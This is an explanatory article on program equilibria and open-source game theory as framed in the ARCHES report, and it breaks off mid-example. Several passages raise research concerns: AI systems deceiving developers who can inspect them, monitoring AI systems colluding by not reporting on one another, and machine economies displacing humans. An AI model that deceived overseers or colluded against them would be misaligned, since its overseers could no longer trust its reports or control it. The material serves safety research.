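# Open-source game equilibria in the ARCHES report: can AI systems that read each other's code avoid conflict?

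## What does ARCHES propose to study, and what does it have to do with conflict?

Open-source game theory studies games in which each player can read the other's decision procedure before acting. The players may be computer programs with visible source code or institutions with published rules. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists the subject among 29 research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI). People hope that AI systems serving different owners could use this mutual visibility to reach stable cooperation where ordinary game theory predicts conflict.

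### The Prisoner's Dilemma with readable programs

The simplest model of a conflict that both sides would rather avoid is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will choose. Cooperating might stand for keeping a truce, and defecting for breaking it. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
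|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both players would get 2 instead of 0 if they could switch to cooperation together, but a player who switches alone drops to −1. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) requires only that a player's outcomes rank in this order, from best to worst: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone.

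Having each player write a program to make the choice changes very little by itself. For example, a program that loops ten times and then cooperates is just a slow way of cooperating (AXRP podcast interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, 2026). The game changes when each program receives the other's source code as input before it acts. A player who switches to defecting in the ordinary game can count on the other's move staying the same, but in the open-source game the other program can read the changed code and respond to it.

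*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes this as a game on two levels. The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, while their designers play a higher-level game by choosing which programs to submit. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the designers' game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither designer gains by replacing only their own. Let U₁(p, q) be designer 1's payoff when designer 1 submits program p and designer 2 submits program q. The pair (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if U₁(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₁(p, q\*) for every program p, and the matching condition holds for designer 2.

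Two programs that always defect satisfy this definition, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium when the code is readable. Two programs that always cooperate do not, because either player could get 3 instead of 2 by submitting a program that always defects. Cooperation is an equilibrium only if each program reads the other's code and cooperates conditionally, so that a player who submits a defector is met with defection and gets 0. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the concept in 2004, achieved this with a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

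### Prepotent AI, and who is responsible for it

Critch, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Krueger, then at the Université de Montréal, wanted to give technical problems to researchers who already worried about extinction from AI. They did not set out to show that AI will probably cause extinction, and they did not rank their 29 research directions. They introduced a few concepts of their own to explain what the problems are for.

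The main concept in ARCHES is prepotent AI. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change even by unanimous agreement. A prepotent system need not be superintelligent, meaning much smarter than the best human minds in nearly every field. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus, which can kill a large animal just by getting past the immune system and copying itself quickly. Misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI, is prepotent AI whose deployment humanity could not survive. They expect prepotent AI to be MPAI unless people make a serious effort to prevent it, because humans need particular air, water, temperatures and food, and most large changes to the planet would take some of these away.

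Critch and Krueger also sort research by how many people rely on how many AI systems. In single/single delegation, one human stakeholder (a person, or an institution united enough to count as one) relies on one system. In multi/multi delegation, many stakeholders rely on many systems. Each label gives the number of stakeholders first, so single/multi means one stakeholder with many systems. They doubt that single/single arrangements will last, because once one person can direct one powerful system, other people will want a share of it, its makers will have reason to sell copies, and competitors will try to reproduce it. Within each arrangement they distinguish comprehension (understanding what a system will do), instruction (telling it what to do) and control (keeping or regaining command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed).

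The ARCHES risk type most relevant to conflict is Type 1a, uncoordinated development of misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI), in which no single team is responsible for the MPAI. In the report's example, Group A deploys a powerful system that lacks one key ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm. Group A's system learns of it, acquires the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Neither group built a prepotent system, and nobody tried to make the combination safe.

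### Direction 12: what happens when one party can see inside another

Direction 12 is titled "Generative models of open-source equilibria". Critch and Krueger start from the fact that a computer can log every internal state it passes through, so people can in principle inspect an AI system completely. How much of the log they can understand depends on progress in other research. Whatever degree of transparency people achieve, Critch and Krueger want to know which long-run patterns of behaviour arise when one party is partly or fully transparent to another. They add that game theorists had done very little work on this.

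ARCHES offers two analogies. In the first, Alice reads Bob's body language so well that she notices when he starts to plan a deception. Bob's thoughts now affect how she treats him before he acts, so he has a reason to think differently. In the second, two nations have many spies in each other's governments. If Nation A starts planning a trade embargo, Nation B hears of it and responds early, perhaps by conceding what A was going to demand or by imposing its own embargo first. The spying could lead to a settlement or an earlier fight, and the analogy gives no reason to expect the settlement.

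Under Direction 12, Critch and Krueger discuss a danger involving developers and their own AI systems. They ask whether a powerful system could learn to deceive its developers even though they can look inside it. Deceived developers might deploy a system without recognising that it was prepotent or misaligned. If such deception is impossible, Critch and Krueger want to know why. They also ask whether the mere existence of a powerful, transparent system might intimidate or corrupt its developers into changing or deploying it in ways that harm the public. Social media may already be a mild case, since a platform gives its developers a constant incentive to make updates that increase engagement, whether or not users are better off.

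Critch and Krueger bring up program equilibrium only when they discuss existing work. They note that open-source agents can reach "cooperative (or defective) equilibria" that are unavailable to agents that can't read each other's code. The words "or defective" matter because people who cite this research as a route to peace tend to think only of the cooperative equilibria.

Critch and Krueger put Direction 12 under single/single control because one human and one fairly transparent system make the simplest case to start from. A reader might expect to find a proposal about rival AI systems under multi/multi delegation instead. They say it also matters whether open-source game equilibria could arise among advanced AI systems, but they say nothing in Direction 12 about preventing wars. Connecting Direction 12 to conflict requires combining it with two other parts of ARCHES.

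### War between AI systems

ARCHES discusses war in Direction 15, "Relationship taxonomy and detection", which is about identifying kinds of relationship between AI systems. Critch and Krueger imagine a war between AI systems that leaves the Earth unsurvivable for people. If warring teams built the systems, the interaction as a whole is an MPAI that no one team built, and the case falls under Type 1a. If one of the teams knew that joining would make the war unsurvivable, the case may be Type 1e (voluntary deployment). If the developers did not expect or intend the war, or its intensity, it could be Type 1b (unrecognised prepotence), 1c (unrecognised misalignment) or 1d (involuntary deployment).

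ARCHES mostly suggests monitoring as a remedy. "Peacekeeping" AI systems might detect a violent relationship and enforce peace, or developers might get a warning and recall their systems. If relationships between powerful systems proved too complex to arrange safely, researchers could argue for building at most one such system, or none.

Program equilibrium suggests a different remedy. Suppose two rival systems face the payoffs above, where defecting means attacking. If each can read the other's code, two conditional programs can maintain a truce that gives each side a payoff of 2, and neither side gains by switching to a program that attacks. Critch and Krueger do not make this argument. They never mention source code in Direction 15, and the closest they come is a remark that the field may need a first-principles approach from game theory or economics. The argument also assumes that the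 war is a Prisoner's Dilemma and that each side can trust the code it reads.

### Direction 29: a place for people

Critch and Krueger list Direction 29, "Human-compatible equilibria", among the directions that Direction 12 would help. Direction 29, which belongs to multi/multi control, aims to find equilibria that include human players and in which the interaction does not destroy or replace them.

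Their example of the opposite is a business owner, also called Alice, who starts a blog to attract clients. Her competitors pay specialist firms to make their blogs rank higher in search results. Alice hands such a firm her blog's layout, then the headlines, and finally the writing, so she had no stable place as a blog writer. The story also shows why Critch and Krueger chose program equilibrium over Nash equilibrium for this purpose. A situation that is not a Nash equilibrium gives somebody an incentive to change strategy, while one that is not a program equilibrium gives somebody an incentive to replace a whole agent, possibly a person.

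A person has no source code to submit, so Critch and Krueger define a human-compatible equilibrium as a triple (H, P, Q), where H is the human, Q is the AI system, and P is a program that models how H makes decisions. P and Q must be in program equilibrium, and P's play against Q must be an excellent predictor of H's play against Q. The triple gives assurance only to the extent that P models H accurately, and Q has to rely on that model too.

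They give three reasons why a game might have no such equilibrium:

- **Speed.** The human may be too slow compared with software that could take over the role.
- **Decision quality.** The human may make worse decisions than the software would.
- **Verifiability.** A computer can produce a record of its internal processes and a human cannot, so others may trust the human less in games that depend on trust.

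With the payoffs above, verifiability can push a person out. Suppose P and Q cooperate and earn 2 each, but H, a person, defects one time in ten. If Q always cooperates with H, it averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. Q would earn 2 with a program whose cooperation it could verify, so Q's owner has a reason to replace H with that program.

A game can guarantee people a place by rewarding only players who pass an "Are you human?" check, and Critch and Krueger ask whether any other kind of game would also guarantee it. They note that transparent systems with different goals can cooperate by simulating or proving things about each other, as Critch had shown using a bounded version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. This is their answer to the possible worry that a program able to reach equilibrium with Q would have to be nothing like a person. They propose next to build a human-compatible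 equilibrium in software, using models from cognitive science in place of people.

### Cooperation that leaves humans out

Critch and Krueger worry that people might use research from Direction 12 to help AI systems coordinate with each other while neglecting coordination between AI systems and humans. They repeat the warning under Direction 29, where they imagine populations of AI systems that interact very stably with one another but badly with people.

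One result ARCHES names is economic displacement (Type 2b), in which AI systems do most of the producing and trading and people have nothing left to bargain with for their survival. Automated companies that could sustain and expand an economy without humans might be prepotent as a group, and their use or waste of resources could make the Earth unlivable. The other result is enfeeblement (Type 2c), in which people who no longer need to work or make decisions grow weaker in body or mind, and may then mismanage the dangerous technologies they have inherited. Critch and Krueger class a self-sustaining machine economy as a Type 1a risk because nobody in particular would have deployed it. A war between rival AI systems can also be a Type 1a risk, so in their scheme, preventing such wars would not guarantee that people are safe.

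In November 2020, Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scored whole fields out of ten by how much they would help with existential safety. He calls the scores entirely subjective. Agent foundations, which includes decision theory and game theory, got 3, though he gave it 8 for educational value, the highest on his list for that measure. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error while interacting, got 2. He thought its most useful projects were those that find cooperation between separately trained agents in competitive settings, because they might reduce destructive conflicts between fleets of AI systems, which harm people as bystanders. That is closer to the hope of avoiding war than anything in Direction 12. But he added that the same work could help machines to cooperate or collude "at the exclusion of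 humans". Interpretability, the study of how to make AI systems' reasoning understandable to people, got 8, partly because he expected transparency between institutions that use a lot of AI to help them cooperate.

In 2021 he turned the worry about exclusion into a story, the "production web", in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies automate their management because any that don't will fall behind. The automated companies negotiate with each other faster and faster, give up human-run banks for digital currencies, and leave regulators without a paper trail. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can make a legal case for harm. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not. The companies deal with each other very well and their machines never go to war, but competitive pressure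 keeps pushing humans out.

Duclaux and colleagues have since taken the suspicion of machine cooperation further. Some safety methods depend on AI systems checking and reporting on one another. If each system has an incentive to report, but all of them achieve their own goals better when none does, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation is collusion against the humans in charge. On this view, a designer may want to limit how much the systems can learn about each other, which is the opposite of making them open-source.

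Critch and colleagues (2022) make the fullest later case for this research. They argue that a Nash equilibrium in a one-off game already requires a good deal of mutual understanding, since each player must come to believe that the other will play their part. Players who can achieve that could often use the same channels to reveal commitments or source code, and so do better than mutual defection. This is plausible for software and for institutions that can open their records to inspection, but checking a rival's program takes much more than knowing its plan. Critch and colleagues also want researchers to study the games before the equilibria, because designers who cannot foresee the outcome of even a single game between their agents can hardly be in equilibrium with one another.

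## How can reading each other's code make cooperation stable?

Two cooperating programs are in equilibrium if neither player can get more than 2 by submitting a different program. Researchers have found three ways to write such programs. A program can compare the opponent's code with its own, search for a proof of what the opponent will do, or run the opponent's code and copy the result.

### Comparing the code

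The simplest program only checks whether the two source files match:

```
if the opponent's code is identical to this code:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described this program in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) built a general theory on it. If both players submit it, each gets 2, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 0.

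The same trick can support many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem", game theorists' name for a result about which payoffs players can reach in equilibrium. Let vᵢ be the lowest payoff that the other players can force on player i, assuming i makes the best possible reply. A set of payoffs is reachable in a program equilibrium exactly when it gives each player i at least vᵢ and the players could produce it by choosing their moves independently, at random if they like. In the proof, all players submit the same file, which lists each player's agreed move and how the others will punish that player for submitting something else.

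In the Prisoner's Dilemma vᵢ is 0, because a player whose opponent always defects can do no better than defect too. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine its terms, which can be very lopsided. In the AXRP interview with Filan (2026), Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8 and the second averages 2.4. The first player accepts this because switching programs would bring at most 0. It would have no reason to switch as long as the second player cooperated at least a third of the time, since its average would not fall below 0.

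The identity check is fragile because any difference in the code ends cooperation, even an extra space or the same rule written in another order ("if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate"). Two players who both want to cooperate then get 0 each. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a file, but this is much harder for people who write complicated programs separately, perhaps years apart. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A designer could add a list of approved variants, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

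### Proving that the opponent will cooperate

A more tolerant program would respond to what the opponent does, whatever its code looks like. Critch and colleagues study one called DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It relies on a formal proof system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Such a system can express statements about any computer program, and a computer can check its proofs mechanically. The number k limits the length of the proofs that DUPOC considers:

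```
DUPOC(k), given the opponent's code:
    for each string of at most k characters:
        if the string is a valid proof that
        the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k):
            cooperate, and stop
    defect
```

DUPOC is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent who defects against it. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and if the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the opponent does cooperate. A player facing DUPOC can therefore get at most 2, never 3, so two DUPOCs are in equilibrium if they cooperate with each other.

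Two copies of DUPOC cooperate when k is large enough. This is surprising because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so the proof seems to need a proof about a proof inside it, without end. No such proof would fit into k characters, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Over several presentations, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% guessed that the programs would defect.

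The proof can start, without retracing the other program's search, from a fact that anyone can read off the code: if a short enough proof of cooperation exists, DUPOC will find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem turns this conditional fact into cooperation. If □P means "P has a proof", the theorem is that if a proof system can prove □P → P ("if P has a proof, then P is true"), then it can prove P.

If a system could prove □P → P for every statement P, Löb's theorem would let it prove anything, even a false statement. When P is "0 = 1", proving □P → P would mean proving that "0 = 1" has no proof, and therefore that the system is free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The premise of Löb's theorem is therefore hard to satisfy for most interesting statements. "DUPOC cooperates with its copy" is an exception because DUPOC's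 code makes the premise true.

Löb's theorem gives no limit on the length of the proof, but DUPOC only searches for proofs of up to k characters. Critch (2016) solved this problem with a bounded version of the theorem. Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a computable length limit that increases with k and eventually exceeds some fixed positive multiple of log k. Suppose the system can prove the following for every k above some threshold: if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k] is true. Then the system can prove p[k] for every k above some second threshold. For DUPOC, p[k] is "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)" and f(k) is k.

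Critch and colleagues sketch the proof in four steps, which go roughly like this:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that says, "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." Logicians have a standard method, the modal fixed point theorem, for building sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose the agents can verify Ψ. They can then also verify that they have done so. Since Ψ says that cooperation follows from its own verification, they can verify cooperation. This step uses nothing about the agents except their ability to find proofs of a certain length.
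3. The agents cooperate once they have verified cooperation, because DUPOC's code says so. So if they can verify Ψ, they cooperate. But that is just what Ψ says, so Ψ is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof of Ψ. Written out formally, they verify Ψ, and the agents cooperate.

Because Ψ refers to itself, the players don't need an endless series of proofs about proofs. The threshold for k still matters in practice. DUPOC(10) defects against everyone because k = 10 is too small for even the easiest proof about an opponent. The two players can choose different values of k, as long as both are large enough.

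The argument doesn't depend on cooperation being better for the players. As Oesterheld tells Filan, "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels, and if two programs each search for a proof that the other will choose a particular label, both will choose it. CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, and so it defects against itself.

### Which opponents DUPOC cooperates with

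DUPOC cooperates with many programs besides its copies. Roughly, it cooperates with any opponent that always cooperates with programs whose own cooperation is easy to verify. One example is CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. DUPOC must find a proof within k characters that the opponent will cooperate, so it defects against even a cooperative opponent if the code is too tangled to analyse within that limit. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage because it gives designers a reason to write code that others can check.

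The earliest work on this idea used programs with no limit on proof length. Vladimir Slepnev first proved the self-play result in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues developed it into a general theory. Their FairBot follows DUPOC's rule but considers proofs of any length. Nobody could run it as written, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether a statement has a proof. But it is easier to analyse than DUPOC and shows why the two players' code doesn't have to match.

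Suppose two people write FairBots separately. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Their code implies □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each part, so both programs would cooperate. This means that if "A and B" has a proof, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it does have a proof. This argument, from Barasz and colleagues, doesn't assume that the programs share any text. The FairBots can be in different programming languages and can even use different proof systems if these have enough in common.

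FairBot and DUPOC both cooperate with a program that always cooperates, which earns them 2 when they could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste and designed PrudentBot to avoid it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3. FairBot and another PrudentBot pass both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with them.

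To show in the second test that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot must rule out FairBot finding a false proof that the defector cooperates. This requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. PrudentBot therefore runs this test in a stronger system that adds the assumption as an axiom. Without the axiom, PrudentBot could not cooperate with its own copy. In 2022, Critch and colleagues still listed the existence of a version with limited proof length as an open problem.

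Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting unconditional cooperators is wise. An opponent might randomly submit either a simple cooperator or a program that tests how others treat simple cooperators. The tester would then punish programs that defect against the cooperator. PrudentBot's extra payoff of 1 is safe only if nobody is running such tests.

### Looking for a simpler proof

Critch and colleagues wanted a more natural proof than their own, because the sentence Ψ has no obvious meaning for the agents. They hoped such a proof could be adapted for human institutions, and asked whether someone could prove Löb's theorem without Ψ, using a proof that refers to itself directly: "This proof is a proof of cooperation; therefore cooperation has a proof; therefore the agents cooperate."

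James Payor found a similar result. Critch published Payor's lemma in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) and explained it in words a little later in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*. Let x be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". The lemma says that if a system can prove □(□x → x) → x, then it can prove x.

The part in brackets, □x → x, means that if there is a proof that the group cooperates, the group does cooperate. Critch calls such a group trustworthy. The lemma's premise is then that the members cooperate once they have a proof that the group is trustworthy. A group that cooperates is trivially trustworthy, so any proof of cooperation gives a proof of trustworthiness, and the members respond to that proof by cooperating. A proof of cooperation therefore leads to cooperation, which is what trustworthy means. Since this reasoning proves that the group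 is trustworthy, its members cooperate.

The proof takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for an approach that first proves Löb's theorem. The proof is not quite what Critch and colleagues asked for, because Payor's lemma needs a stronger premise than Löb's theorem. It applies to agents that check for trustworthiness, not to DUPOC, which checks for cooperation itself. A designer starting from scratch could choose the new rule. Payor's lemma uses weaker logical assumptions, which may matter for agents that hold uncertain beliefs instead of proofs. According to *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023), a probabilistic version holds in a setting where Löb's theorem fails.

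### Running the opponent's program

Instead of using proofs, a program could find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code, with itself as the other player. It could then copy the move that comes out. But if both players submit this program, each run starts another run and neither program ever finishes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with a small amount of unconditional cooperation:

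```
with probability e:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program against this one
    and copy its move
```

Suppose both players submit this program. Each run has a chance e of ending immediately, so the chance that a chain continues past n runs is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The average chain has 1/e runs, or ten when e is 0.1. The last run always cooperates, and each earlier run copies the move of the run after it, so both players cooperate every time. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

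Now suppose one player switches to a program that always defects. With probability e, the other program cooperates without running the defector's code, and the defector gets 3. Otherwise it runs that code, gets defection as the output, and defects too, so the defector gets 0. The defector's average payoff is 3e, which is less than 2 whenever e is below 2/3.

Defecting only some of the time does not help either. A player who defects with probability d gets 2 − d(2 − 3e) on average, so any defection lowers the average when e is below 2/3. With e at 0.1, for example, defecting one time in ten gives an average of 1.83. The player also can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because the submitted program receives the same input in both.

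Unlike DUPOC, this program is slightly exploitable, since it sometimes cooperates with a defector. A smaller e reduces the loss but makes the program slower:

| e | Constant defector's average | Program's average against the defector | Average runs when both players use the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 100 |

With more than two players, the method can start simulations faster than they end. If each run starts two more with probability 1 − e, this happens whenever e is below one half. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by having the programs share random numbers. Each program receives a long list of them and stops simulating if the first is below e. Otherwise it deletes that number and passes the rest to every program it runs, so all the simulations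 stop at the same entry. The programs still repeat a great deal of work, which makes the average running time infinite for small e, but storing and reusing results makes it manageable.

When the players share one list of random numbers, these programs can support essentially every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, and some that require players to coordinate their random choices. They can't support all of these outcomes without a shared list. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates who get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. One pirate can submit a program that defects three-quarters of the time. The other programs simulate it using their own random numbers, so they often punish at the wrong moments, and that pirate averages more than 10.6 pieces whatever the punishment. No simulation-based program can fully avoid this problem.

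It does not arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. Each player gains 3 if the other cooperates and loses 1 if they cooperate themselves. Cooper and colleagues show that when payoffs are sums of separate contributions from each player's move, as they are here, private random numbers are enough to support any payoffs that the players can produce independently and that exceed each player's vᵢ.

### Cost and tolerance

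The identity check needs by far the least computation of the three methods, since it only compares two files. DUPOC as written is too slow to be practical, because it tries strings in alphabetical order, and with an alphabet of 30 characters there are more strings of length 100 than atoms in the observable universe. Simulation takes about 1/e program runs, each of which may be quick or slow.

Critch and colleagues reply that their theorem doesn't depend on the order in which DUPOC searches for proofs. If DUPOC tries the proof of its own cooperation first, two copies can finish in a fraction of a second. Once that proof is available, the time needed doesn't rise as the players demand more safety, whereas simulation gets slower as e shrinks. The reply is convincing for copies, but less so for opponents that DUPOC's designer did not foresee, because a proof prepared in advance may not fit them.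 Critch and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between speed and flexibility. They conjecture that DUPOC could run on an ordinary computer with existing proof software, and ask how much the two versions could differ before it stopped working. Duclaux and colleagues have since used the proof-checking language Lean to verify the outcomes of games between such programs, which is easier than having the programs find the proofs while they play. Oesterheld suggests that a compiler could also speed up simulation by recognising the repeating pattern and skipping to the result.

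Proof search and simulation are much more tolerant than the identity check. Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that DUPOC, CIMCIC, the simulation program and a slightly relaxed PrudentBot all cooperate in any pairing, provided e is at most 2/3. PrudentBot needs relaxing because the simulation program occasionally cooperates with a defector. The identity check cooperates with none of them. Two designers who had never spoken could therefore pick different programs from these four and still get 2 each.

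The choice between proof and simulation may depend mostly on what kind of program the opponent is. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI systems. A program can simulate a network as long as it can run it.

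## When does reading each other's code fail to prevent conflict?

Players who can read each other's code can still end up with a payoff of 0 each. Their programs may find proofs that lead to defection, they may make incompatible demands, or they may not understand the code they read. Even when the players do cooperate, their cooperation may harm other people.

### Proofs that lead to defection

CUPOD, or "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", looks kinder than DUPOC because it cooperates by default:

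```
CUPOD(k), given the opponent's code:
    for each string of at most k characters:
        if the string is a valid proof that
        the opponent defects against CUPOD(k):
            defect, and stop
    cooperate
```

CUPOD never exploits a cooperator, for the same reason that DUPOC cannot be exploited. When k is 10, which is too small for any useful proof, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, but when k is a billion, it finds the proof of defection and defects too.

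Two CUPODs with a large k defect against each other. The proof uses the same argument from Löb's theorem that shows two DUPOCs cooperate, but here the self-fulfilling prediction is of defection. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to human institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other. If each is ready to defect once it can confidently predict that the other will, opening their records could start a conflict that ignorance had prevented.

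When DUPOC plays CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjectured this in 2022 but could not prove it. An argument from symmetry may not work, even though the two programs look like mirror images. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker, so a proof about one program might have no equally short counterpart about the other.

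Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem in November 2026 for a proof system designed to make the swap work. Its language has one symbol for each action, and its only axiom about them is that one equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The names that sentences use for programs also have to change correctly, so Duclaux and colleagues build the action symbols into those names. The argument then takes four steps:

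1. DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it. CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects against it.
2. Swapping the actions turns each program into the other, and so turns one of these statements into the other. Either both have a proof within the limit or neither does.
3. If both had one, DUPOC would cooperate while CUPOD defected. That is impossible because DUPOC is unexploitable.
4. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action. DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

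With the payoffs used here, a designer choosing between the two programs faces this game when k is large:

| | Player 2 submits DUPOC | Player 2 submits CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits DUPOC** | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| **Player 1 submits CUPOD** | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

DUPOC earns more against either program, so self-interested designers would both choose it and get 2 each. This supports the advice of Critch and colleagues that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first become more like DUPOC. But the advice only helps designers who can predict what their programs will do, and experts have made wrong predictions.

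### A safeguard that always defects

One such mistake concerns DIMCID ("Defect if My Cooperation Implies Defection from the opponent"). DIMCID defects if it can prove that the opponent defects if DIMCID cooperates, and otherwise it cooperates. It is meant to pre-empt exploitation. Critch and colleagues set its game against an unconditional cooperator as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects in this game, and against every other program too once k is large enough.

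The mistake comes from the meaning of "if" in formal logic, where "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whether or not B is true. Suppose a short enough proof shows that DIMCID defects. A few more lines turn it into a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects", because "DIMCID cooperates" is false. DIMCID finds this proof and defects. So a short enough proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does, so even an unconditional cooperator gets −1 against this supposedly defensive program.

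CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, also relies on an "if" statement but avoids the trap. A short enough proof that CIMCIC defects would make it cooperate, so no such proof can exist.

Programs can also miss a chance to cooperate because they cannot prove that another program's search will fail. A search for proofs of up to k characters can fail without any proof of that length confirming the failure. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so it defects. No proof of at most k characters can confirm that the search fails and the program defects, because that would be the proof the program was searching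 for.

Proving that a proof search will fail can take a longer proof than the search itself allowed, and how much longer is an open question in logic. This affects DUPOC when it meets a program that defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent is CUPOD. The program finds no such proof about DUPOC, so it cooperates. But DUPOC may not be able to prove within its own limit that the search will fail, in which case it defects against a program that cooperates.

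### Incompatible demands

Even designers who understand their programs perfectly have to choose among many equilibria. These include mutual defection and unequal bargains, such as one where one player always cooperates and gets an average payoff of 0.8, while the other cooperates 60% of the time and gets 2.4.

Suppose both players want the larger share. Each submits a program that cooperates 60% of the time with an unconditional cooperator and defects against everything else. Neither program is an unconditional cooperator, so both defect and each player gets 0. Either player would have done better by submitting an unconditional cooperator, which would have earned 0.8.

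*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that rational players can end up in conflict if they have the wrong beliefs about each other. In its example, two people have AI assistants negotiate the time of a meeting. Each person gets a payoff of 3 from their favourite slot, 1 from the other's favourite, and 0 if there is no meeting. Each expects the other to submit a program that insists on its owner's favourite slot but gives way to a program that never budges. The best reply is a program that never budges, so both people submit one. The two programs can read each other's code but weren't written to use it, and the meeting doesn't happen.

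Timing can make the problem worse. If player 1 visibly commits to the program that demands the larger share, player 2 does best to cooperate unconditionally and take 0.8. So each player wants to commit first, and readable code makes that commitment more believable. If checking the other side's code takes time, both may lock in their demands before either has seen the other's.

### Safe Pareto improvements

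A partial answer is to agree in advance on a less harmful way to disagree. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call one "safe" if the players can be certain that nobody will be worse off, without estimating how the bargaining would otherwise have gone.

They imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts. With armies behind them, the representatives face these payoffs:

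| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

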